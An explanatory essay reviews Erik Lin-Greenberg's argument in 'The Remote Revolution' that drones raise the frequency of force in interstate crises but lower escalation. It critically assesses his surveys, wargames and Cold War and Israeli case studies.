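# Erik Lin-Greenberg's "The Remote Revolution": how drones change crises between states

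## What the book argues

Erik Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) argues that drones lead states to use force more often in crises with each other, but that the incidents that follow are less likely to grow into wider conflict than similar incidents involving aircraft with people on board. Drones are remotely controlled aircraft with no crew on board. Militaries use them for surveillance, strikes, or both, and about 100 countries now have access to them. Lin-Greenberg is a political scientist at MIT. He is also a former US Air Force officer who now commands a reserve squadron, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

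Lin-Greenberg's earlier Columbia University dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), opens with two incidents from the autumn of 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Moscow denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, bombed a Turkish supply convoy, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, moved to halt Russian tourism to Turkey and announced sanctions.

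The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) describes the pair as a "grim A-B test", a comparison of two versions of something that differ in one detail. But these two incidents differed in several. The aircraft were of different kinds, and the jet was shot down second, after Moscow had already let one loss pass. The jet also had a pilot who died, so nobody can tell from this pair how Russia would have responded if he had parachuted to safety. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges in his dissertation that the same incident never happens twice, once with a crew and once without, so he ran wargames and surveys alongside his historical case studies.

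### The view he disputes, and his terms

Many scholars and officials expected drones to make the world less stable. Theories of the "offence-defence balance" hold that leaders start wars more readily when technology makes attack look easy. Rational choice theories hold that states fight as long as they expect to gain more than they lose. Both suggest that states would get into wars more easily if they had a weapon that spared them casualties.

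Lin-Greenberg agrees with these theories that states use force more when it carries little risk. But in his dissertation he criticizes them for concentrating on the decision to start fighting. Carried further, the offence-defence logic implies that leaders will keep escalating for as long as the risk stays low. He thinks they often stop, because when they can send a weapon at little risk, they also lose little if it is destroyed.

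The dissertation defines a crisis as a period of tension in which a change in how states deal with each other raises the chance of military hostilities. It defines escalation as a rise in the intensity of a conflict, a widening of its scope (for example, to new places), or both. Herman Kahn, an American Cold War strategist, described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from the first signs of a crisis through political gestures to all-out war.

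Escalation control means keeping a crisis short of sustained armed conflict and confined to a limited area. Two states could skirmish for years and still have escalation under control, as long as no broader war followed. This is a generous standard, and it matters whenever Lin-Greenberg describes drones as stabilising.

The argument applies to cases of substitution, in which a drone takes on a mission that an inhabited aircraft or ground troops could have carried out. According to the dissertation, the theory fits best between states of roughly equal military strength, since each can do the other serious harm. It is therefore not mainly about the American campaigns against militants in Pakistan and Yemen, which shaped much of the public debate about drones.

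### From an empty cockpit to a mild reply

The book's causal argument starts with what a state stands to lose when an aircraft is shot down. Drones are often cheaper than crewed aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022), a journal article on which the book builds, puts a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane at $17 million and a similarly capable Predator drone at just over $4 million. But Lin-Greenberg thinks lives matter more than money. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that it had no crew. Casualties can reduce public support for a leader, and in his dissertation Lin-Greenberg extends the point to autocrats, who answer to the coalition that keeps them in power.

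Because drones don't put a crew at risk, they change which missions look worthwhile. The dissertation treats the choice as a calculation of expected value, which is the value of the objective times the chance of success, minus the expected losses. If the objective and the odds stay the same but the expected losses fall, some missions that did not justify risking a crew now justify risking a drone. This gives leaders options between doing nothing and sending people. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes the book's phrase for this, a "menu of options", and its warning that reduced risk creates a "moral hazard". The term comes from insurance, where people who will not bear the full cost of an accident take less care to avoid one. The same calculation can also favor sending a crew. If an inhabited bomber can carry the payload needed against a hardened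 target and the drone cannot, the better odds may outweigh the danger to the crew.

A commander who sees a foreign drone cross the border may assume that its owner will tolerate the loss, partly because he would tolerate it himself. Shooting it down removes a threat, signals displeasure and may yield wreckage to study or bargain with. Lin-Greenberg therefore expects states to shoot at drones more often than at inhabited aircraft. He still considers this compatible with escalation control, since the commander fires only because he expects a limited response. That control is fragile because it depends on both governments interpreting the loss of a drone in the same way.

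How a state responds to losing a drone largely decides whether the crisis grows. The 2022 article argues that states retaliate less harshly for a lost drone than for a lost inhabited aircraft. It calls this "remote-controlled restraint" and gives two kinds of reasons for it.

Governments retaliate for both instrumental and emotional reasons. Instrumentally, a government hits back to weaken its rival's capacity to attack again, to deter it from doing so, or to avoid looking weak to voters and future opponents. It also has reason to keep its response proportionate, because an excessive one invites a larger counterattack. Losing a drone therefore justifies little retaliation. The emotional reasons stem from anger. When a crew is killed or captured, people become angry, want to punish the attacker, and accept more risk. The loss of a drone arouses less anger.

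Calculation and less anger would both lead to the same mild reply, so Lin-Greenberg examined what players in the wargames said as well as what they decided. He grants that the two reasons are hard to separate. The difference matters in practice because restraint based mostly on calculation should weaken when the drone is scarce or militarily vital, while restraint based mostly on less anger should hold as long as nobody dies.

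Using drones also makes it possible for governments to stay silent about an incident. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a planned summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev fell through. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone, because Moscow would have been embarrassed to admit the intrusion and Washington would have ignored the matter in public. No one can test that claim, but it shows why a captured pilot matters, since he is evidence that neither government can dismiss.

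### Intelligence and honour

The publisher's summary of the book gives intelligence gathering as another reason why drone operations might stay contained. States often fight because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, and drones can correct such errors. Their pictures may show that a rival is not preparing to attack, or that it is too strong to be worth attacking. According to the dissertation, drones can fly beneath cloud that blocks some satellites and circle over a site for longer than inhabited aircraft. States can also resume drone flights after a loss. The United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union after Powers's capture but kept sending drones over China despite losing several.

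Drones may also show that a rival has crossed a red line, or where it keeps its missiles. Lin-Greenberg admits in his dissertation that drone intelligence could prompt a strike that leaders would not otherwise have launched, or help a state plan a first strike on a rival's nuclear arsenal. More information therefore does not always calm a crisis, and its calming effect is less dependable than the restraint states show after losing a drone.

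The other reason is honour. The book argues that a drone attack is less of an affront to the target state and so less likely to provoke an aggressive response. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation adds that an aircraft without a crew may look like a smaller violation of sovereignty than a piloted aircraft or soldiers on the ground. But it also says that when a strike hits a country's citizens or infrastructure, the public may demand retaliation with little thought for whether the aircraft had a pilot. The honour argument therefore looks more convincing for a reconnaissance flight than for a bombing.

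### New rungs on the ladder

Lin-Greenberg sums up these effects by saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Zimmerman's *A new world of warcraft* describes an example from June 2019, when Iran shot down a drone to show its displeasure at American activity in the Persian Gulf but left inhabited reconnaissance aircraft alone. Destroying the drone was stronger than a diplomatic protest but weaker than killing an aircrew. The Trump administration announced that, since no Americans had died, it would not retaliate with lethal force, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

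Lin-Greenberg told Shulman, for *Of Arms and Algorithms*, that this middle ground lets states "do something without doing too much". It gives a government that would otherwise have killed a crew a less escalatory option. But it also gives a government an easy way to escalate when it would otherwise have responded only with words.

### The four mechanisms of 2019

Most of this chain was already in place in the dissertation, which called the theory "technology-enabled escalation control" and divided it into four mechanisms.

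| Mechanism in the dissertation | What it predicts | Counterpart in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Increased initiation | States launch more operations when drones can replace inhabited aircraft or ground troops | Moral hazard and the wider menu of options |
| Tempered or tailored targeting | States send drones to gather intelligence more readily; what they learn heads off large operations (tempered) or makes strikes more precise (tailored) | Better intelligence |
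| Restrained retaliation | States respond less harshly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of an inhabited aircraft | Restraint after losses |
| Amplified aggression | States act more forcefully against a rival's drones because they expect a milder reaction | Shootdowns as low-risk signals |

Honour has no separate row in the table. In the dissertation it is part of restrained retaliation, because a state that loses people feels insulted and wants to avenge them. The book's summary applies the idea to the other side, the state that a drone attacks.

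Tempered and tailored targeting also each combine two claims. The first is that states will send drones to gather intelligence more often than they would send crews, and the second is that this intelligence limits the violence. Evidence that states send drones more often does not show that the intelligence limits violence.

The other three mechanisms form a decision tree. One state chooses between doing nothing, sending an inhabited aircraft and sending a drone. If it sends an aircraft, its rival decides whether to shoot it down. If the rival does, the first state chooses no response, a minor one or a large one. The dissertation gives no probabilities for the branches, but the chance of serious escalation is the chance that the aircraft flies, times the chance that the rival then shoots it down, times the chance that the owner then retaliates heavily. Drones raise the first two chances and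 lower the third.

Drones can make each flight less likely to cause serious escalation and still raise the total number of serious escalations, as some invented figures show. Over a period of tension, a state with only inhabited aircraft might fly 20 missions, lose 5% of them and retaliate heavily for 80% of the losses, which gives 0.8 serious escalations on average. With drones, it might fly 60 missions, lose 30% and retaliate heavily for 5% of the losses, which gives 0.9. The chance of serious escalation per flight falls from 4% to 1.5%, but the state flies three times as many missions. If it retaliated heavily for half as many drone losses, the total would fall to 0.45. Lin-Greenberg's central comparison is between similar operations, so it can be correct whether the total rises or falls.

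### The limits he sets

According to the publisher's summary, the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than commonly argued. Lin-Greenberg is more careful, calling his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" and denying that drones prevent war. A leader may still use them against a target whose loss no government would tolerate. Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University, notes that Lin-Greenberg also concedes on page 164 that drones "reduce the bargaining range in which rivals can find peaceful negotiated ...". Because both rivals lose something by fighting, there are usually some deals that both would prefer. When they stand to lose less, fewer such deals remain.

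The dissertation lists other ways restraint could fail. A commander could mistake a reconnaissance drone for the start of an offensive. An attack might hit the ground stations or communications links that a drone relies on, which could seem much more serious than destroying the drone itself.

Drone incidents might also stay small because leaders send drones only where little is at stake. Lin-Greenberg responds in his 2022 article that China flies them over disputed waters and that the United States has deployed them to the Baltics and Central Europe. These examples show that drones operate where the stakes are high, but leaders may still prefer inhabited aircraft for the missions most likely to start a fight. This is one reason the experiments matter so much to his case.

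Lin-Greenberg's position on repeated drone losses has shifted a little. His dissertation holds that a state that keeps losing drones would at worst retaliate in kind, because no one dies. By 2022 he allowed that mounting losses could lead to a more escalatory response, especially if they left the state unable to carry out its military operations. A country with a small drone fleet would probably reach that point sooner than one with a large fleet.

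## Wargames and surveys on sending, attacking and losing drones

Lin-Greenberg used surveys and wargames to test his predictions about sending, attacking and losing drones. He reported the results in his 2019 dissertation and his 2022 article, and the book may present them differently.

Each survey respondent received one version of a crisis, chosen at random. The respondents were American officers, nearly all from the Air Force, and a separate group of American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For the wargames, 28 people with military experience worked in seven teams at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in November 2017.

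### Sending

In one survey's scenario, a rival state that had threatened its neighbours was developing chemical weapons, and the United States planned to destroy the factory. All 78 officers read that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force and that the mission had a moderate likelihood of success. Of those whose plan used drones, 63% would launch it, compared with 31% for inhabited bombers and 8% for special forces on the ground. The groups were small, at about 26 officers each, but the gaps between them were large.

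The public did not share this preference. Among 303 adults who read the same scenario, 57% would launch the raid with drones, 52% with bombers and 61% with ground forces, and chance could easily explain the differences. Lin-Greenberg suggests that these respondents may have cared mainly about stopping chemical weapons, or lacked the knowledge to judge the military risks. He also points out that leaders don't consult the public on whether to launch a raid.

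In another survey, Lin-Greenberg asked 1,609 adults whether they approved of the government's plan, a question closer to the public's actual role. He also varied the chance of success.

| Force in the plan | Approved when success was unlikely | Approved when success was likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 16% | 53% |
| Inhabited aircraft | 20% | 61% |
| Drones | 40% | 77% |

In this survey people did prefer drones, but they cared more about success. They approved more of a ground mission that would probably succeed than of a drone mission that would probably fail. The dissertation presents this survey as an improvement on the one with 303 people, but it was carried out in 2017, over a year before the smaller one. The smaller survey was therefore a later test in which the effect did not appear, and the change of question may or may not explain why.

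McDonald and Walsh (2020) also found no difference in public support between drone strikes and ground troops. Their work deals with the problem of information equivalence. A survey experiment isolates the effect of drones only if mentioning drones doesn't change what else respondents assume about the crisis. But respondents may assume that the threat is grave or the fighting will last when they read that the government is sending troops, and picture a quick strike on a few militants when they read about drones. Those assumptions could create or hide a difference in approval.

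Lin-Greenberg's scenarios partly address this problem by giving the odds of an enemy attack and of success, but respondents still had to guess how many civilians might die and what would happen next. If McDonald and Walsh are right, leaders gain less public support by choosing drones than the first link of the argument assumes. That link would then depend mostly on leaders' and officers' wish to protect crews, and the officers' answers are better evidence of that wish.

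In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked about all three decisions in a survey for *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. It surveyed 259 American adults, 263 Indian adults and 656 people with more knowledge of defence, nearly half of whom had served in the military. Respondents imagined a territorial dispute in which their side's aircraft had a 50% chance of being shot down. Almost 52% of the American public approved of sending drones, about ten points more than approved of sending inhabited aircraft. The other two groups leaned the same way by smaller margins. The scenarios did not state the odds of success, which makes them more vulnerable than Lin-Greenberg's to the problem of information equivalence.

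In the first round of the wargame, each team had to photograph a suspected terrorist training camp near a tense border. They could use an MQ-1 Predator drone or a crewed MC-12 aircraft, and they read that both could collect similar intelligence. Six of the seven teams sent only the drone. "I don't want a Gary Powers incident," said one player, who worried about seeing captured Americans on television. The seventh team planned to use both after a special forces veteran argued that a crew would notice more than a camera.

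However, every team had to send something, so the round shows which aircraft players preferred when the mission was already settled. It can't show that drones lead to missions that would not otherwise happen, and Lin-Greenberg says it is not a direct test of that claim.

### Attacking

The 78 officers also considered an attack aircraft that was approaching a coalition base in the Middle East and ignoring radio calls. For half of them it was a Shahed 129, an Iranian drone, and for the other half a Su-25, a piloted jet. Lin-Greenberg asked for the highest level of response they considered appropriate. Of the 39 officers facing the drone, 20 (51%) would shoot it down, compared with 4 of the 39 facing the jet (10%). Most of those facing the jet would go no further than sending fighters to intercept it.

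The public was also more willing to shoot down the drone (36%) than the jet (9%). In the CNAS survey, 72% of the American public approved of shooting down a rival's drone over disputed territory, and 45% approved of shooting down an inhabited aircraft. Indian respondents were also more willing to shoot at the drone, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the long dispute over Kashmir may have made Indians more willing to fire at either.

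Lin-Greenberg meant the Shahed and the Su-25 to seem equally threatening, but the officers did not see them that way. In explaining their answers, 59% of those facing the drone mentioned its hostile intent or the need for defence, against 36% of those facing the jet. One officer wondered whether the jet was having radio problems. This is another case of the information equivalence problem, so the five-to-one ratio probably combines a belief that the drone was more dangerous with a belief that shooting it down was safer. Only the second belief is part of Lin-Greenberg's theory.

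A later round of the wargame illustrates both beliefs. Four teams faced a CH-4, a Chinese-made attack drone, heading for an American air base, and three faced a Su-25, a piloted attack jet. The Su-25 teams asked whether the pilot was lost or defecting. The CH-4 teams mostly assumed an attack, and one player called the intrusion a "unilateral attack" moments after reading the scenario.

The teams' plans differed less than the survey answers did. No team ordered its forces to open fire immediately. All three Su-25 teams would first send fighters to intercept the jet, and two would fire warning shots before considering anything stronger. The CH-4 teams also set conditions, such as shooting only if the drone was armed or refused to turn back, but they skipped some of the intermediate steps. One reason, a fighter pilot pointed out, was that a drone has nobody on board to see a warning shot.

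Some remarks support Lin-Greenberg's view that players assumed Katunia, the rival in the game, would care as little about losing a drone as they would. One player, interviewed afterwards, called shooting down a drone a "non-escalation". But Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that no one explicitly described this reasoning, and only one of the four CH-4 teams discussed whether shooting the drone down might escalate the crisis. The evidence that people fire on drones more readily is therefore stronger than the evidence for his explanation.

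### Losing

In the main wargame, each team played a US military planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the loss of an American aircraft, while note-takers recorded the discussion. In the scenario, Dakastan, a fictional US ally in Central Asia, was in dispute with its autocratic neighbour Katunia over an oil-rich border region. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and wreckage fell inside Katunia. The aircraft was an MQ-1 drone for four teams and an MC-12 for three, with a crew of four whose remains appeared on Katunian television.

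Lin-Greenberg calls this a comparative wargame. In most wargames, all the players receive the same information or the designers change the situation from one round to the next, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one detail. He instead ran parallel games and changed only the aircraft and the consequences of losing it. He invented the countries so that officers could speak freely without revealing classified plans.

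None of the four drone teams recommended strikes. They chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. All three MC-12 teams planned strikes. One targeted a missile launcher, and another targeted aircraft hangars, hoping to avoid killing many people. The third would attack any Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

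The recorded discussions help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone made jokes ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a crew were angrier. An Army colonel said, "The gloves are off," and an Air Force officer called recovering the bodies "an automatic choice."

Three of the four drone teams worried about their country's reputation, though Lin-Greenberg had expected them to worry little about it. "Yes, they destroyed only material, but we need to deter future activity," said one player. According to the dissertation, one team agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for a show of force because a strike might escalate the crisis. These teams thought the loss deserved a response but held back, mainly because they feared a wider conflict.

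The MC-12 teams were also cautious. In one, a cyber officer wanted to move forces into position first and use them only if Katunia did not change its behaviour. An aviator wanted to hit the launcher that had fired, and an Army officer wanted to hit a whole company of launchers. The team agreed to attack a single launcher with an American aircraft from Dakastani airspace.

Lin-Greenberg concludes that the players' discussions were mostly calculation, with some emotion, so the value of the lost drone matters to how they responded. They saw the Predator as old and "mostly disposable", and one joked that Katunia was helping to retire it. An officer on a drone team said that for an "extremely sensitive aircraft" the United States could send special forces or carry out a strike. The players might have responded differently to the loss of an expensive, secret drone.

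### How much seven teams can show

In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) compares wargames to drug trials, which need many patients to rule out chance. Ideally he would have run hundreds of games, but military professionals have little time for them. In his 2022 article, he does not claim to draw statistical inferences from the games and treats them more like case studies, in which the discussions matter as much as the outcomes.

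A simple calculation, not Lin-Greenberg's, shows how likely this result would be by chance. Suppose three of the seven teams would have ordered strikes whichever aircraft they lost. There are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven, so the chance that these were exactly the three MC-12 teams is 1 in 35, or about 3%. But one of those teams planned to strike only if Katunian forces hampered the recovery. If only the other two count as retaliating, the chance that both would be MC-12 teams is 1 in 7.

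The order of the rounds is a more serious problem. According to the schedule in the dissertation's appendix, all four drone teams faced the shootdown before the approaching attack aircraft, while all three MC-12 teams faced it afterwards. A team that has already dealt with one Katunian provocation may be more willing to retaliate after the next. Lin-Greenberg varied the order to guard against such effects, but this schedule makes it impossible to separate the effect of the order from the effect of the aircraft type. Players were not assigned entirely at random either, because four who arrived without registering became their own team. The surveys avoid the order problem because their software shuffled the scenarios.

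All the players had American military or defence backgrounds, and half held enlisted rank. Elected leaders might care more about public opinion. Lin-Greenberg replies that military planners shape the options leaders see, and he recommends further games with civilians and players from other countries. The opponent was also a poor match for his theory, because the game set the United States against a much smaller country rather than a rough equal.

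The teams responded to a script rather than to a live opponent. Lin-Greenberg chose this design because an umpire's rulings between two sides could introduce bias, and because it doubled the number of games he could run. But each game ends after one reply, so the games can't show how Katunia would have answered a strike or a show of force.

Players may have been bolder in the wargames than they would be in a real crisis, because no lives were at stake. Lin-Greenberg answers that professionals take wargames seriously because they may one day face a similar crisis. Low stakes would also have affected both sets of teams, so they are more likely to distort how forceful the plans were overall than to create the difference between the two sets.

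### A dead pilot or a missing one

The MC-12 crew always died in the wargame, so it can't show whether players responded differently because of the deaths or because the aircraft had a crew at all. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 officers. In the survey's scenarios, a rival shot down either a drone or an inhabited aircraft, whose pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Officers chose from five responses, scored from 1 to 5: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot of the inhabited aircraft survived.

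The dissertation gives detailed figures for 78 officers and for the public. The table includes only the 802 members of the public who, like the officers, read that the rival was militarily strong.

| What the United States lost | Officers: average score | Officers: chose an airstrike | Public: average score | Public: chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone | 3.11 | 21% | 2.50 | 6% |
| An inhabited aircraft; US forces rescued the pilot | 3.68 | 32% | 3.18 | 15% |
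| An inhabited aircraft; the rival held the pilot | 3.74 | 26% | 3.36 | 19% |
| An inhabited aircraft; the pilot died | 4.24 | 57% | 3.48 | 23% |

Among the public, the average score is 0.98 higher when a pilot dies than when a drone is lost. Most of that difference, 0.68, appears even when the pilot comes home safely. The officers' scores follow a similar pattern, but with about 20 people in each group, the gap between a drone and a rescued pilot could be due to chance. The pilot's death made a much bigger difference to whether officers wanted an airstrike.

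These answers bear on the Russian jet of 2015. They suggest that a government might respond more harshly to losing a jet than a drone even if the pilot parachuted to safety, though probably less harshly than if he died. Lin-Greenberg offers two possible reasons. An attacker who fires at an inhabited aircraft shows he is willing to kill, and the pilot survives only by luck. The aircraft may also seem more expensive than a drone. The survey can't rule out the second reason, because it compared a U-2 spy plane with a Global Hawk drone without telling respondents what each was worth.

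About a fifth of the officers surveyed chose an airstrike after losing a drone, although no drone team in the wargame did. The officers answered alone, whereas players who suggested strikes had to persuade their teammates. On one drone team, more senior members quickly rejected the suggestion.

CNAS asked whether people would support escalating by shooting down the rival's next military aircraft, crewed or uncrewed. Among the American public, 23% approved after the loss of a drone and 64% after the loss of an inhabited aircraft. The more expert group answered similarly. Across the whole survey, however, people who had served in the military were more likely than others to support escalation after the loss of a drone, which suggests that they saw less difference between the two losses.

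Indian respondents were much more willing than Americans to escalate after losing a drone. They were somewhat more willing to escalate after losing an inhabited aircraft than after losing a drone, but that difference was not statistically significant. India has a long-running territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed neighbour, so its situation is closer to the crises in Lin-Greenberg's theory than an American dispute with Katunia is. States may therefore show less restraint after losing a drone in some of the places where restraint matters most.

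## Case studies: US Cold War reconnaissance and Israel's drone use

Officers who answered surveys or played wargames knew that nobody would die because of their choices, but leaders in real crises lack that assurance, and some of them leave records of why they acted. For his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg read thousands of pages from American archives, including documents that the Air Force declassified at his request, and interviewed dozens of officials and officers. He used this material to write two histories, one of American reconnaissance in the Cold War and one of Israel's drones since the late 1960s. The book also covers both countries, with case studies that run to May 2022 according to Alnajar, and may describe some events differently from the dissertation.

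The American case study rests largely on memos and minutes from the time. For Israel, where few recent military records are public, Lin-Greenberg relied on interviews and on published accounts, many of them by veterans or by writers close to the military. Some of his Israeli sources were explaining a policy they had helped run, so their evidence deserves more caution.

### Why Washington wanted drones

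Between 1950 and 1960, communist air defences shot down at least seven American reconnaissance aircraft, with the loss of 76 service members. In April 1960 Ryan, a company that made target drones, told the Air Force that sending U-2s over hostile countries was unnecessarily risky, and offered a drone with cameras instead. The Air Force showed little interest. It had already invested in a very fast spy plane, the SR-71, and some of its leaders disliked the idea of pilotless aircraft.

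The Soviet Union shot down Gary Powers's U-2 the next month, and the Air Force changed its mind. In February 1962 it signed a contract for the drone that became the Lightning Bug. A cargo aircraft released the drone in mid-air, and the drone took photographs along a programmed route. It then parachuted down over friendly territory or was caught by a helicopter, and analysts developed the film.

Air Force papers show that the motive for using drones was to protect pilots. One assessment described the drone as ideal for high-risk areas because it posed "no threat to the life of a pilot", though it also noted the money saved.

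A memo from October 1969 is better evidence, because it records a choice. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked President Nixon which aircraft should photograph southern China. The crewed options were the U-2 and the SR-71. The drones were TAGBOARD, which flew at more than three times the speed of sound, and a version of the Lightning Bug. Kissinger put the risk of losing an SR-71 or a TAGBOARD at virtually zero, and rated the U-2 and the Lightning Bug about equally likely to survive an attack. Only the two drones are ticked. The ticks are unsigned, but Lin-Greenberg thinks they are probably Nixon's.

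Few historical cases match the wargame's design this closely. Each drone had a crewed counterpart that was about as hard to shoot down, although the aircraft also differed in what they could photograph. Unlike the wargame's players, Nixon could also have sent nothing, as the State Department advised. The memo is therefore some of the best evidence that drones lead to missions that would not otherwise happen. Nixon authorised four TAGBOARD flights through Chinese airspace in all, and the United States recovered no film from any of them.

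At other times officials chose crewed aircraft. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, they considered using drones that were being tested in Florida, but a U-2 could cover more ground, and Air Force leaders did not want to risk revealing the secret drones to the Soviets. Over the whole Cold War, the United States used drones for reconnaissance much less than crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's explanation is that early drones were less capable, which fits his view that leaders weigh the odds of success against the danger to a crew. But this explanation also makes his prediction hard to disprove, because either choice can be made to fit it afterwards.

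### Silence over China

American drones began flying over China in 1964. Pilots from Taiwan were already flying American-supplied U-2s there, and China shot down four of them between 1962 and 1965. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that this arrangement allowed Washington "to keep out of this entirely". The United States could therefore stay quiet about losing even a crewed aircraft, as long as the pilot was not American.

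In November 1964, China announced that it had shot down an American drone. The White House press secretary said he knew nothing about it. A colonel who helped oversee the flights later said that the policy, if China announced a loss, was "don't deny it; but don't acknowledge it." By the end of April 1965, China claimed to have shot down five drones and had put wreckage on display in Beijing, where more than 30,000 people reportedly came to see it. The US government still did not comment, and the flights continued.

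Lin-Greenberg presents the US response to drone losses over China as restrained retaliation, but he notes that the United States did not retaliate militarily for crewed aircraft lost in Chinese airspace either. Such flights broke international law, so a loud complaint would have drawn attention to the American violation. The drone flights were also illegal, which gave Washington a reason to keep quiet that was unrelated to the absence of a crew.

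A missing crew did create pressure to attempt a rescue, which can widen a crisis even when nobody wants revenge. In February 1968 two unarmed Navy aircraft strayed near the Chinese island of Hainan, and Chinese fighters shot one down. The Navy proposed sending a helicopter with fighters to protect it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised against it, putting the chance of a conflict with China at perhaps 60%. Johnson settled for a search by an aircraft that stayed just outside Chinese airspace.

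Lin-Greenberg's dissertation also uses China's shootdowns as evidence that states attack drones more readily. The shootdowns alone can't establish this, because China fired at crewed aircraft too and Lin-Greenberg does not compare losses with the number of flights. The minutes of a May 1964 National Security Council meeting are more useful. Officials discussed whether to replace the U-2s over Cuba with drones, and Bundy predicted that the Cubans would act "much more promptly" against a drone. McNamara thought the switch would look like weakness. He believed the flights could continue for several weeks under fire, but that the United States would have to respond somehow if Cuba "knocked out drone after drone".

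No wargame player spelled out this reasoning, that a rival will shoot at a drone because it expects little retaliation. However, it was an American guess about Cuban behaviour, and nobody tested it because the U-2s kept flying. McNamara's last remark also shows that a top official already saw a limit to how many drones a state could lose quietly.

### The 31 deaths of 1969

On 15 April 1969, two North Korean fighters shot down a US Navy EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people on board. It was the largest single loss of American aircrew in the Cold War. Planners prepared strikes on North Korean airfields, and Nixon's staff drafted a speech announcing an attack. Alexander Haig, then Kissinger's military assistant, argued that the deaths removed a reason for holding back. When North Korea seized the Navy spy ship *Pueblo* the year before, it took the crew prisoner,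 and American retaliation might have endangered them.

Nixon did not order the strike. He resumed reconnaissance flights and sent 23 warships, including four aircraft carriers, with over 350 planes to manoeuvre off the North Korean coast for a week. His advisers feared a second Asian war while the United States was fighting in Vietnam, and a military study found that American forces in Korea had supplies for only 28 days of ground combat. Kissinger later described the decision as "a close call" that probably should have gone the other way.

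Even this restrained response went far beyond anything Washington did after losing a drone over China. But the EC-121 was in international airspace, and officials wanted to defend the right to fly there and deter further attacks. Both aims would have applied to a drone over the same sea. Nixon thought North Korea was "testing us", and he had criticised Johnson for failing to respond with force over the *Pueblo*. The deaths clearly added to the pressure to respond, but we can't tell from this episode how much.

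Within about a month, the Pentagon approved a drone that could take over some signals intelligence collection, and the drone flew its first operational mission in February 1970. Officials evidently believed that losing a drone would cause less trouble than losing a crewed aircraft.

### Would the 1960 summit have survived?

Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the Paris summit would very likely have survived the loss of a drone. His claim is strongest on the American side. Washington first claimed that a weather research plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then exposed this story as false by revealing that he had the pilot alive, and Eisenhower accepted responsibility. Without a prisoner, Eisenhower could have said as little as Johnson's officials later did about China.

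The Soviet side of the argument is weaker. Moscow might have been too embarrassed to admit the intrusion, as Lin-Greenberg supposes, but Beijing put the drones it shot down on display. Khrushchev also announced that his forces had shot down an American plane before he revealed that he held the pilot. He might have announced shooting down a drone just as proudly, and then had to decide whether to meet the president who had sent it.

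American officials later doubted that drones were harmless to diplomacy. In 1968 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had the flights over southern China suspended, partly because so many drone missions might look deliberately provocative. When Nixon was preparing to restore relations with Beijing, his staff worried that an incident over China could ruin the effort, as the U-2 had ruined the 1960 summit. In September 1971 Nixon stopped all reconnaissance flights over China, including drone flights. A drone in 1960 would have given both leaders an easier way to save their summit if they wanted to, but the evidence is not strong enough to say that it would "very likely" have been saved.

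The main prediction about retaliation concerns the state that loses an aircraft, but in the 1960 crisis the angry party was the state that shot the aircraft down.

### Israel's campaign between wars

Israel's first military drones were three remote-controlled hobby planes with cameras. In July 1969 the army flew them over the Suez Canal to photograph Egyptian positions behind high sand barriers. Until then, Israeli agents had sometimes travelled to Egypt through Europe, posing as Egyptians, to photograph sites just across the canal. Israel later bought reconnaissance drones from Ryan, built its own with live video, and had armed some of them by the 2000s.

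Israel came to use drones in what it calls the "campaign between wars," continuing low-intensity operations that aim to delay the next major war by striking enemies' weapons and commanders early. Israel added this policy to its published military doctrine in 2015. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, told Lin-Greenberg that drones let states "do many little things instead of going to war."

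In January 2009, Israeli intelligence learned that Iranian rockets had arrived in Sudan on their way to Gaza. One drone reportedly followed the convoy carrying them through the desert, and armed drones then destroyed 23 trucks and killed 43 smugglers. Some press reports credited fighter-bombers with part of the attack. Israel did not openly admit to the raid, but Prime Minister Ehud Olmert said shortly afterwards that strikes "near and far" strengthened Israel's deterrence. By destroying the weapons, Israel also warned Iran and Hamas that it could reach their supply lines. According to Schleusener, the book describes similar signalling in episodes involving Syria and Hezbollah, where drones gave Israel an option between a symbolic warning and a large attack.

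Israel has mostly ignored the loss of its own drones. It took no visible action after Iran reported shooting one down in 2014, or after losing one over Lebanon and reportedly another over Sudan in 2015. "Nobody cares when a drone is lost," an Israeli intelligence officer told Lin-Greenberg. But when Ron Arad, an Israeli navigator, was captured in Lebanon in 1986, Israel searched for him for decades and suffered more casualties in commando raids during the search. Israel's adversaries have their own reasons to be content with shooting down drones. An Israeli air base commander recalled that all the aircraft Syria boasted of shooting down after the 1973 war were drones.

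As with China, though, most of these flights were secret intrusions, so a government would have to admit that its drone was over Sudan before it could retaliate for the loss.

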